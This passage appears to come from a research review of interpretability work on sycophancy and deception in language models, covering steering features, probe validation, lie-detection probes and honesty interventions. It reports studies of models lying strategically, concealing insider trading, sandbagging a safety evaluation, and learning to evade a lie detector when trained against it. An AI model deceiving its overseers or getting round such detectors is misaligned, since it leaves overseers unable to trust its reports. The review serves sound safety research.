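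Sun, Jun and colleagues (2026), in *No Matter Who You Are*, propose that the reason is addressivity, their term for the way a chat model speaks to someone rather than continuing a text as a base model does. In training, speaking to someone goes together with pleasing them, so recognising an addressee might itself bring on sycophancy.

To test this, they varied three cues: the chat template, an instruction to converse instead of continuing a text, and a first-person instead of a third-person speaker. For each cue, they used a sparse autoencoder to find the feature that differed most between the two conditions and steered with it. In the chat models, 58 of 60 comparisons changed significantly in the expected direction for Gemma 2 9B and 54 of 60 for Llama 3.1 8B. In the base models, none of 32 did for Gemma and four of 32 for Llama. Steering with random features had no such effect.

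Adding the conversation feature affected social sycophancy more than factual sycophancy. With the feature added, the Gemma chat model dropped 85% of its correct MMLU answers, up from 75%. Its score for emotionally validating people who asked whether they had behaved badly rose from 0.50 to 0.81. In Llama, the share of correct answers dropped rose only from 72% to 75%. The conversation feature may partly encode a chatty tone, which would raise the validation score without making the model more deferential.

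Sun, Jun and colleagues also trained base models with "John" instead of "user" as the label for the human speaker. The trained models were about as sycophantic towards speakers with other names, which suggests that having an addressee matters more than who it is. In the 9-billion-parameter model, the first stage of this training increased the validation score from 0.04 to 0.45, but the rate of dropped answers barely changed, from 58% to 59%. The effect of chat training on sycophancy may therefore depend on which behaviour is counted as sycophancy.

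### A direction that disappeared under cross-validation

Aamir and Bin Adil looked for an early sign that a model would give in to a user's pushback. They recorded the residual stream at every layer of Qwen 2.5 1.5B and Llama 3.2 1B at the last token of the prompt, after the pushback and before the model's second reply. They then compared episodes in which the model gave in with episodes in which it held firm.

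Some questions are easier to overturn than others, so a simple difference in means might only capture the topic. They therefore compared episodes within each question and averaged over the N questions that had both outcomes:

v = (1/N) Σ [average activation when the model gave in − average activation when it held firm]

In a pilot with 26 episodes of each kind from 13 questions in Qwen, a simple difference in means seemed to work, with an AUROC of 0.81. But they had calculated this on the same episodes they used to build the vector. Each episode pulls its group's average slightly towards itself, so it scores a little higher for its own group even if the labels mean nothing. With m examples in each group and d independent coordinates of pure noise, the gap between the groups' average scores is about

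√(2d / m) standard deviations

For m = 26, just 20 noisy coordinates give a gap of 1.24 standard deviations, which corresponds to an AUROC of 0.81. Qwen's activations have 1,536 coordinates, but these are far from independent.

Their validation protocol had four parts:

1. They left out all episodes of one question, built the vector from the rest, and scored the episodes they had left out.
2. They shuffled the labels within each question 20 times and repeated the procedure, to see what meaningless labels would produce.
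3. They ran the same procedure on an easy distinction, whether the prompt contained pushback at all.
4. They set a pass mark in advance: an AUROC of at least 0.70 and more than two standard deviations above the shuffled average.

| | Qwen 2.5 1.5B | Llama 3.2 1B |
|---|---|---|
| Questions with both outcomes | 48 | 40 |
| AUROC on the data used to build the vector | 0.62 | 0.71 |
| Best cross-validated AUROC | 0.58 | 0.55 |
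| Threshold from shuffled labels | 0.57 | 0.58 |
| Cross-validated AUROC for presence of pushback | 1.00 | 1.00 |

In Aamir and Bin Adil's pilot, the AUROC fell from 0.81 to 0.53 when they held out whole questions. With the full data, neither model came near the pass mark. Qwen's result was just above its shuffled threshold, but it was the best of 28 layers, which makes the margin less impressive. Because neither model passed, they followed their prespecified plan and did not ablate the direction.

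The control is an easy test because a prompt with pushback is longer and has a different format, which the researchers say probably explains much of what the control direction detects. A perfect score shows that the procedure can find an obvious signal, but not that it would find a subtle one. The models are also very small, and *A Capitulation Direction Emerges With Scale and Is Causally Load-Bearing* argues that larger models do develop such a direction. The null result rules out a strong linear signal at one position in two small models. It is also a good reason to distrust any direction that researchers have tested only on the data they used to build it.

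### Reading before the reply and after it

Many of the studies that seem to disagree measure activations at different points. Once a model has written "You're right, my apologies," a probe can detect sycophancy from those words alone. A gate, meaning an internal signal that controls whether the model agrees, must be readable before the model writes those words.

| Study | Where it read activations | What it compared |
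|---|---|---|
| Arditi and colleagues | Template tokens before the reply | Harmful and harmless requests |
| Aamir and Bin Adil | Last prompt token | Giving in and holding firm |
| Buchan | Last prompt token | Agreeing and disagreeing |
| Pandey | Last prompt token | Users who are wrong and users who are right |
| Chen and colleagues | Last prompt token, just before the answer | A stated opinion and none |
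| Wang and colleagues | Answer position | A stated opinion and none |
| Sun, Kong and colleagues | Option tokens and last prompt token | A persuasive passage and a neutral sentence |
| Vennemeyer and colleagues | End of the finished reply | Sycophantic agreement and all other replies |
| Sun, Jun and colleagues | Average over the reply | Signs of an addressee and their absence |

The results from finished replies don't establish that the model settled on agreeing before it replied. The signal Vennemeyer and colleagues measured was much weaker two tokens earlier. Genadi and colleagues trained their near-perfect probes on dialogues that included the model's second reply, and Baez and colleagues found that in Gemma, the words of the replies alone predicted whether the model gave in almost as well as their probes did. Steering with vectors from finished replies can still change behaviour, as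 Genadi and colleagues did with vectors from attention heads, but this doesn't show that those vectors determine, before the reply, whether the model will agree.

Several findings show that, before it answers, a model represents which answer the user favours and often whether the user is wrong. But it could represent these facts about the user's claim equally well whether or not it was about to defer. Only two studies, one by Buchan and one by Aamir and Bin Adil, compared activations at the last prompt token according to how the model went on to respond. Buchan's probe did predict agreement, but his examples cover very different topics, so recognising the topic could account for much of its success. Comparing episodes that share a question removes this advantage, and doing so left little signal in the two small models.

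Sun, Kong and colleagues do show a clear separation between successful and failed persuasion. The output of the layer 17 head stayed with the correct option when persuasion failed and jumped to the promoted option when it succeeded. By that point, however, the two cases differ in the answer itself.

A model may agree with the user without first representing a choice to please them. Suppose the model gives the correct option a score of 5 on a question it knows well and 3 on one it knows less well, and the user's stated opinion adds 4 to a wrong option that starts at 0. The model picks the correct option on the first question and the user's option on the second, although the opinion adds the same amount both times. Agreement would then depend on which option scores higher when the model retrieves the answer.

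Open conversation could work differently again, because the model can apologise before it answers. An apology doesn't commit it to giving in, though, as the T-Rex example showed. Chen and colleagues supplied the opening words of the reply themselves, so no apology could influence the answer. To test whether models settle on deferring before they start to write, researchers would need to give a larger model the same stated opinion many times and compare the questions on which it gives in with those on which it doesn't. They would also need to match the two sets of questions for how strongly the model favours the correct answer without a stated opinion.

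## Which failures of honesty look localized

When a user suggests a wrong answer, a few attention heads carry that answer to the point where the model selects its own, and disabling those heads often restores the correct answer. Other failures of honesty may depend on more of the network. One hypothesis is that a failure is localized when a social or contextual cue overrides an answer the model already has, and spread out when it depends on what the model believes or plans.

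The design of transformers gives some reason to expect failures triggered by a cue, such as "I believe the answer is (B)", to be localized. Only attention can carry information from the cue's tokens to the token where the model answers. If a few attention heads carry most of that information, blocking them should restore the answer the model would have given without the cue. A model with a false belief has no better answer for an intervention to recover. A plan to deceive may combine a goal, an audience and what the model has already said, so different plans may use different parts of the model.

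### Few directions or few components

A behaviour can be localized because a few directions in the residual stream control it, or because a few components, such as attention heads, produce it. Suppose one head writes (3, 0) when a model defers on a fact and (0, 3) when it defers on a matter of taste. The same head produces both kinds of deference, but in perpendicular directions. If instead 100 heads each write (0.1, 0), their total is (10, 0). Subtracting that one vector cancels the whole effect, but removing any one head reduces it by only 1%.

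Some behaviors in real models seem to be localized by direction and others by component. Refusal is localized by direction. The heads that carry a user's opinion are localized by component, because what they carry changes with the answer the user names. In Pandey's experiments, opinions and factual errors shared heads but not directions, while in Llama 3.1 70B, removing one direction had an effect and disabling the shared heads had no clear effect. A failed search for a single direction therefore doesn't rule out a small set of heads, or vice versa.

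### Five failures on the same points

| Failure | Does the model hold the right answer? | What triggers the failure | What has changed it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deference to a stated opinion | Usually, if researchers check first | A user's claim | Disabling a few heads |
| Instructed lying | Yes | An instruction to deceive | Intervening on a few heads |
| Strategic deception | Probably, but it is hard to verify | A goal that the truth would harm | Honesty training and prompts |
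| Hallucination | Usually not | A question beyond the model's knowledge | Persona vectors, which add no knowledge |
| Repeating common misconceptions | Sometimes | A question with a popular wrong answer | Truthfulness prompts and steering |

If the hypothesis about cues and plans is right, deference and instructed lying should look localized and hallucination should look diffuse. Strategic deception is the most informative case because this hypothesis predicts that it won't look like deference, while a simpler hypothesis, that any failure is localized as long as the model holds the right answer, predicts that it will.

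### Lying on instruction

Instructed lying seems to involve few components. According to Pandey, one earlier study traced it to 46 attention heads in five layers of Llama 2 70B, and another found that 12 of 1,024 heads were enough to reduce lying to the level of ordinary hallucination. In Pandey's own patching experiments on Phi-4, restoring the connections from the heads that lying shares with sycophancy closed 90 to 102% of the gap between clean and corrupted prompts. Restoring connections from other heads closed almost none of it.

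Probes can also detect an instruction to lie from a model's activations. Most later work follows the method in *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes* (Goldowsky-Dill et al., Apollo Research, 2025). One system prompt tells the model to be honest and another tells it to be deceptive. The reply begins with the same fact in both cases, such as "The blue whale is the...", and a probe is trained to distinguish the two sets of activations. The researchers leave out the last five tokens of the reply so that the probe can't rely on whether the statement turns out to be true.

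A probe built this way might detect the instruction rather than the lie. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* gives some evidence of this in Llama 3.1 8B. Four of its five deception probes had an AUROC above 0.95 on scenarios where the honest and deceptive replies were identical and only the system prompt differed. On role-play scenarios, where the prompt was the same and only one reply was false, the best probe reached 0.706. The original probe scored 0.964 on those scenarios in a 70-billion-parameter model, so larger models may represent the lie more clearly.

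In the same experiments, steering changed the model's judgments more than its behavior. Adding a deception vector often made the model more likely to call a transcript deceptive, but a judge's ratings of the model's own replies moved by at most 1.4 points on a ten-point scale. By contrast, a sycophancy vector raised the judge's rating on arithmetic questions from about 1 to 9.4, but the coherence score fell to 4.2 at that strength, so many of the replies were probably too garbled to count as sycophancy.

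### Deception in pursuit of a goal

Strategic deception means misleading someone to serve a goal, without an explicit instruction to lie. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues tested their probe on a model that concealed insider trading and on one that deliberately underperformed on a safety evaluation. They reported that the probe caught at least 96% of deceptive replies at a threshold meant to flag 1% of harmless ones. Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026), in *Did you lie?*, a study from the UK AI Security Institute, found that the released code set that threshold incorrectly, using individual token scores pooled across replies rather than each reply's average score. After the correction, the probe caught 73.2% of deceptive replies.

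*The MASK Benchmark* (2025) aims to measure honesty separately from accuracy by comparing the beliefs a model states in a neutral setting with what it says when pressured to contradict them. Larger models answered more accurately but were no more honest, so missing knowledge can't be the main cause of their dishonesty.

Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, tried the Apollo method on ten datasets, five from MASK, using replies from Gemma 2 9B. The standard probe's AUROC ranged from 0.984, where a prompt explicitly told the model to lie, to 0.374 on one MASK dataset. A value below 0.5 means the probe usually rated honest replies as more deceptive than lies. In one example, the model plays a Boeing spokesperson instructed to protect the company's reputation, and the probe flags a truthful answer about a software fault. Natarajan and colleagues suggest that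 the probe may score truthful replies as deceptive when the role calls for a lie.

They then trained 2,000 probes with different prompts, facts, layers and tokens. The choice of honest and deceptive prompts accounted for 70.6% of the variation in performance, and the choice of layer for only 2.7%. They conclude that the probes detect the intention to deceive, although probes that detected which instruction the model had received would produce the same pattern.

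Matching a probe to the type of deception improved detection. The standard probe had an average AUROC of 0.689, the best single probe had 0.721, and choosing the best of 16 specialised probes for each dataset gave 0.797. The last figure is optimistic because the researchers chose each probe using its score on the same dataset. When they split each dataset in half, the probe that did best on one half also did best on the other 45% of the time, compared with about 6% by chance.

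Cooney and colleagues studied deception that comes from training. They trained 13 models to hide something, including one that treats every user as a woman. It uses feminine word endings when translating a user's sentence about going to the bakery into French, but replies that it has no information if the user asks whether it thinks they are male or female. The table shows how well detectors did on such models and on the same base models when a prompt told them to lie. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of lies caught and the share of honest replies passed, so guessing scores 0.5.

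| Detector | Balanced accuracy: prompted / trained lying | AUROC: prompted / trained lying |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo probe | 0.85 / 0.52 | 0.91 / 0.75 |
| Probe on the model's answer to "did you lie?" | 0.81 / 0.65 | 0.87 / 0.75 |
| Classifier using answers to 50 unrelated questions | 0.85 / 0.50 | 0.93 / 0.62 |

A language model that read the trained models' written reasoning did better, with a balanced accuracy of 0.82. This comparison favours the language model, because Cooney and colleagues kept only the cases in which the hidden belief was visible in the reasoning.

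Training may not explain the whole drop. When the researchers used a system prompt instead of training to produce the hidden belief about gender, the Apollo probe and the unrelated-questions classifier still did little better than guessing, so these two methods may never have been suited to that kind of lie. The probe on "did you lie?" kept a balanced accuracy of 0.85, so training probably did weaken its signal.

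*The Secret Agenda* (2025) reports that adjusting sparse autoencoder features whose labels mentioned deception did not stop models from lying strategically. The labels may have been wrong, or the lying may come from computation spread over many features. The same methods did reveal some clear patterns in a simpler insider-trading task.

These results are evidence against a single direction for all deception, as the cue hypothesis predicts, but they don't show that any particular kind of deception is diffuse. Natarajan and colleagues also trained probes on examples from each dataset, and these scored at least 0.993 on nine of the ten. Each kind of deception may have its own clear direction, or the probes may have learned each dataset's format. The experiments covered directions and features but not attention heads, so they don't show whether a few heads produce a given strategic lie.

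### Interventions that make models more honest

*Evaluating honesty and lie detection techniques* (Wang, Treutlein and colleagues, 2025), from Anthropic, compares several ways of making models honest. It uses five settings in which Claude models give false answers that they seem able to correct. In one, Claude Sonnet 3.7 answers a question about capturing WiFi passwords correctly when the user has a legitimate purpose, but wrongly when the user wants to steal a neighbour's connection. The methods could not use examples from these settings, because developers won't have labelled examples of the lies that matter most.

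Training on unrelated examples of honest replies raised the average honesty rate from 27% to 52%, and adding prompts that encourage honesty raised it to 65%. Steering with an honesty vector did worse than these methods. Asking the model whether its statement was true detected lies with an average AUROC of 0.82, and asking the honesty-trained version gave 0.88. Probes for truth did worse than asking.

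Since generic training helped across different settings, the failures may have a common cause. But fine-tuning can change weights throughout a model, so we can't tell from the improvement where that cause is. The WiFi question would be a good test of the cue hypothesis, because the model answers it correctly unless the prompt includes a remark about the user's purpose. If the hypothesis is right, patching the few attention heads that carry the remark should restore the correct answer.

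Honesty vectors have had more success in helping one language model judge another's replies. Eshuijs, Chaudhury and colleagues (2025), in *But what is your honest answer?*, asked Gemma 2 2B to comment on short poems, either "objectively" or after the user had said they really liked the poem. From a single example, they trained a vector that made the objective reply more likely even after the user's praise. A judge model then scored each original reply for sycophancy, with the steered reply beside it for comparison.

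The judge gave the flattery-prone reply a higher sycophancy score than the objective one on 42.3% of poems without the steered reply and on 76.7% with it. The average gap between the scores grew from 0.9 to 2.5 points out of 10. Some of this gain could come from having any second reply to compare. When the judge saw the two original replies side by side, with no steering, it scored the flattery-prone one as more sycophantic on 88.7% of poems.

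A vector trained on one example of false credentials also helped the judge recognise other kinds of manipulation, such as emotional pressure and invented consensus. This may not reflect a general honesty direction, because a prompt triggered the manipulation in every case and the training optimised the vector to cancel the effect of such a prompt. The result fits the idea that cue-driven failures are easy to reverse, but it gives no evidence about deception that a model plans for itself.

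### Hallucination and common misconceptions

When a model hallucinates, it makes a false statement without having the right answer. A persona vector can change how often this happens, probably by changing how readily the model answers when it lacks the facts, but it can't supply the missing facts. Hallucination might therefore have a localized part, the tendency to answer anyway, and a diffuse part, the missing knowledge.

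Natarajan and colleagues included probes for hallucination and ignorance among seven controls. The controls' scores formed a cluster separate from the 16 deception probes, with correlations of 0.47 to 0.84 between them. Models therefore seem to distinguish making things up from deceiving. However, the researchers built these probes from instructions to behave in each way, so the distinction may not hold for real hallucinations, which occur without instructions.

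In some replies, a model follows a cue to a wrong answer and then justifies it with something like a hallucination. Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize*, showed models a series of questions in which a star marked the right answer, then put the star beside a wrong one. Models often chose the starred answer and, when asked why, gave a reason based on the subject matter without mentioning the star. The rate of such explanations rose from 51% at 4 billion parameters to 78% at 27 billion. The star overrides the correct answer, as a user's opinion can, but the explanation may be a different failure, because the model may have no access to what determined its choice.

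Common misconceptions are also a mixed case. When Genadi and colleagues steered the heads involved in giving in to users, the share of correct first answers on TruthfulQA barely changed, going from 52.4% to 54.8% in Gemma and from 51.8% to 51.2% in Llama. Those heads therefore don't account for much of the models' tendency to repeat misconceptions. Steering along a truthful direction did improve first answers, although the same study found that it had little effect on giving in.

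A system prompt that told the models to be truthful raised first-answer accuracy by more than steering the heads did, about 10 points in Gemma and 7 in Llama. The prompt contained no facts about the questions' topics, so the models must already have been able to answer some of the questions they were getting wrong. On those questions, the popular answer seems to override the correct one much as a user's opinion does. On the other questions they got wrong, the models may have learned the misconception as fact.

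### Training a few heads, or training against a probe

Two projects from 2024 tried to reduce sycophancy through narrow changes in training. Chen, Huang and colleagues, in *From Yes-Men to Truth-Tellers*, traced the components involved and tuned only a small share of the attention heads. Papadatos and Freedman, in *Linear Probe Penalties Reduce LLM Sycophancy*, penalised the score of a sycophancy probe. In outline, with λ for the strength of the penalty:

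adjusted reward = original reward − λ × (sycophancy score from the probe)

Tuning a few heads can reduce sycophancy even if those heads caused little of it. Suppose ten heads each add 1 to a score that determines whether the model defers. Retraining one of them to add −9 brings the total to zero, although that head supplied only a tenth of the original effect. To find out whether the heads were responsible, researchers would have to disable them in the model as it was before tuning.

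Penalising a model for its score on a sycophancy probe carries another risk, because the model can lower the score by representing deference in a way the probe misses, without deferring less. *Avoiding AI Deception* (2025) found that training against a lie detector can produce either honesty or evasion. Honesty was more likely when the detector caught most lies, when the model learned from existing replies instead of generating new ones, and when a strong penalty kept the model close to its original behaviour. With a detector that caught about 68% of lies, strengthening that penalty cut the rate of deception from a peak of 95% to as little as 25%. Developers who train against a sycophancy probe would need a separate measure of sycophancy to check that the behaviour has changed too.

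### Whether an intention has a place in the model

Angelou and Smith raise a more basic objection in *A Problem to Solve Before Building a Deception Detector*. Calling a reply deceptive describes an intention, which may not match any single variable inside the model. Saying that a chess program is trying to trap its opponent's queen may predict its moves well, but the program may contain only a search through positions and a way of scoring them. A deception detector could likewise be designed to find a variable that doesn't exist.

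Researchers label more than one kind of behaviour as lying. Hopkins and colleagues discuss an argument by Smith and others that many misleading outputs are reflexes. A stick insect misleads predators without planning to. A model that has learned to deny a fact may do so just as automatically, or it may have come to believe the denial. Cooney and colleagues add that proving a model believes the opposite of what it says is itself a kind of lie detection, so researchers can build test cases only from lies they already have some way to detect.

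Hopkins and colleagues collected about 200,000 examples across 12 settings and trained Gemma 3 models to report whether they had lied. The AUROC rose from 0.60 to 0.95 on the types of lie used in training, but stayed at 0.70 to 0.75 on new types. More varied training data didn't help. Detectors trained on one form of sycophancy worked reasonably well on others, but detectors trained on other lies almost never recognised deliberate underperformance. Hopkins and colleagues think the detectors learned the surface form of each setting, such as agreement with the user or a denial of ability, rather than a general concept of deceit.

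Such failures would follow from Angelou and Smith's argument, but they don't prove it, because unreliable labels could also make detectors fail. When GPT-5 reviewed the examples with access to the full evidence, about a quarter of the labels changed.

The objection is weaker for sycophantic agreement, which is defined only by the model's answers, so no one has to show that the model meant to please. If "sycophancy" instead means trying to win favour, the objection applies to sycophancy probes as fully as it does to deception probes.

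A behavioural definition also has problems. Hopkins and colleagues found that adding a user's opinion sometimes changed an answer at random, either towards the opinion or away from it. Counting every change towards the user as sycophancy therefore overstated the amount of sycophancy, so researchers need repeated trials to separate deference from noise. Even a clear definition doesn't guarantee a single mechanism. A model can give in when a user suggests an answer or when a user only expresses doubt, but the two cues work largely through different attention heads.

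### Why easy steering doesn't make a behaviour shallow

A behaviour can be complex even if one vector can switch it on or off. Suppose a model combines information about its goal, its audience and the chance of discovery over twenty layers, then stores the result as one number and lies if that number is positive. Subtracting 10 from the number could stop the lie without changing the earlier computation. Refusal may be similar, since one direction controls it but recognising a harmful request can require a lot of knowledge about the world.

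Failed steering is just as hard to interpret, because the vector or the layer may be wrong. In *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models*, probes detected sycophancy best at layer 19, but steering changed the model's judgments most at layers 6 to 10. An experiment that steered only at layer 19 could have missed the effect and made the behaviour look diffuse.

The available methods also make cue-driven failures easier to localize. Activation patching needs both a run in which the model answers wrongly and one in which it answers correctly, and removing a user's remark from the prompt provides the correct one. When a model believes a misconception, there is no correct run to copy from, and a strategic lie may depend on a whole scenario instead of one removable sentence. Some of the apparent difference between localized and diffuse failures could therefore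 come from the experiments. Misconceptions that a truthfulness prompt corrects would allow a fairer comparison, because they provide both runs. Researchers could then test whether a few attention heads promote the popular answer, just as a few carry a user's opinion.
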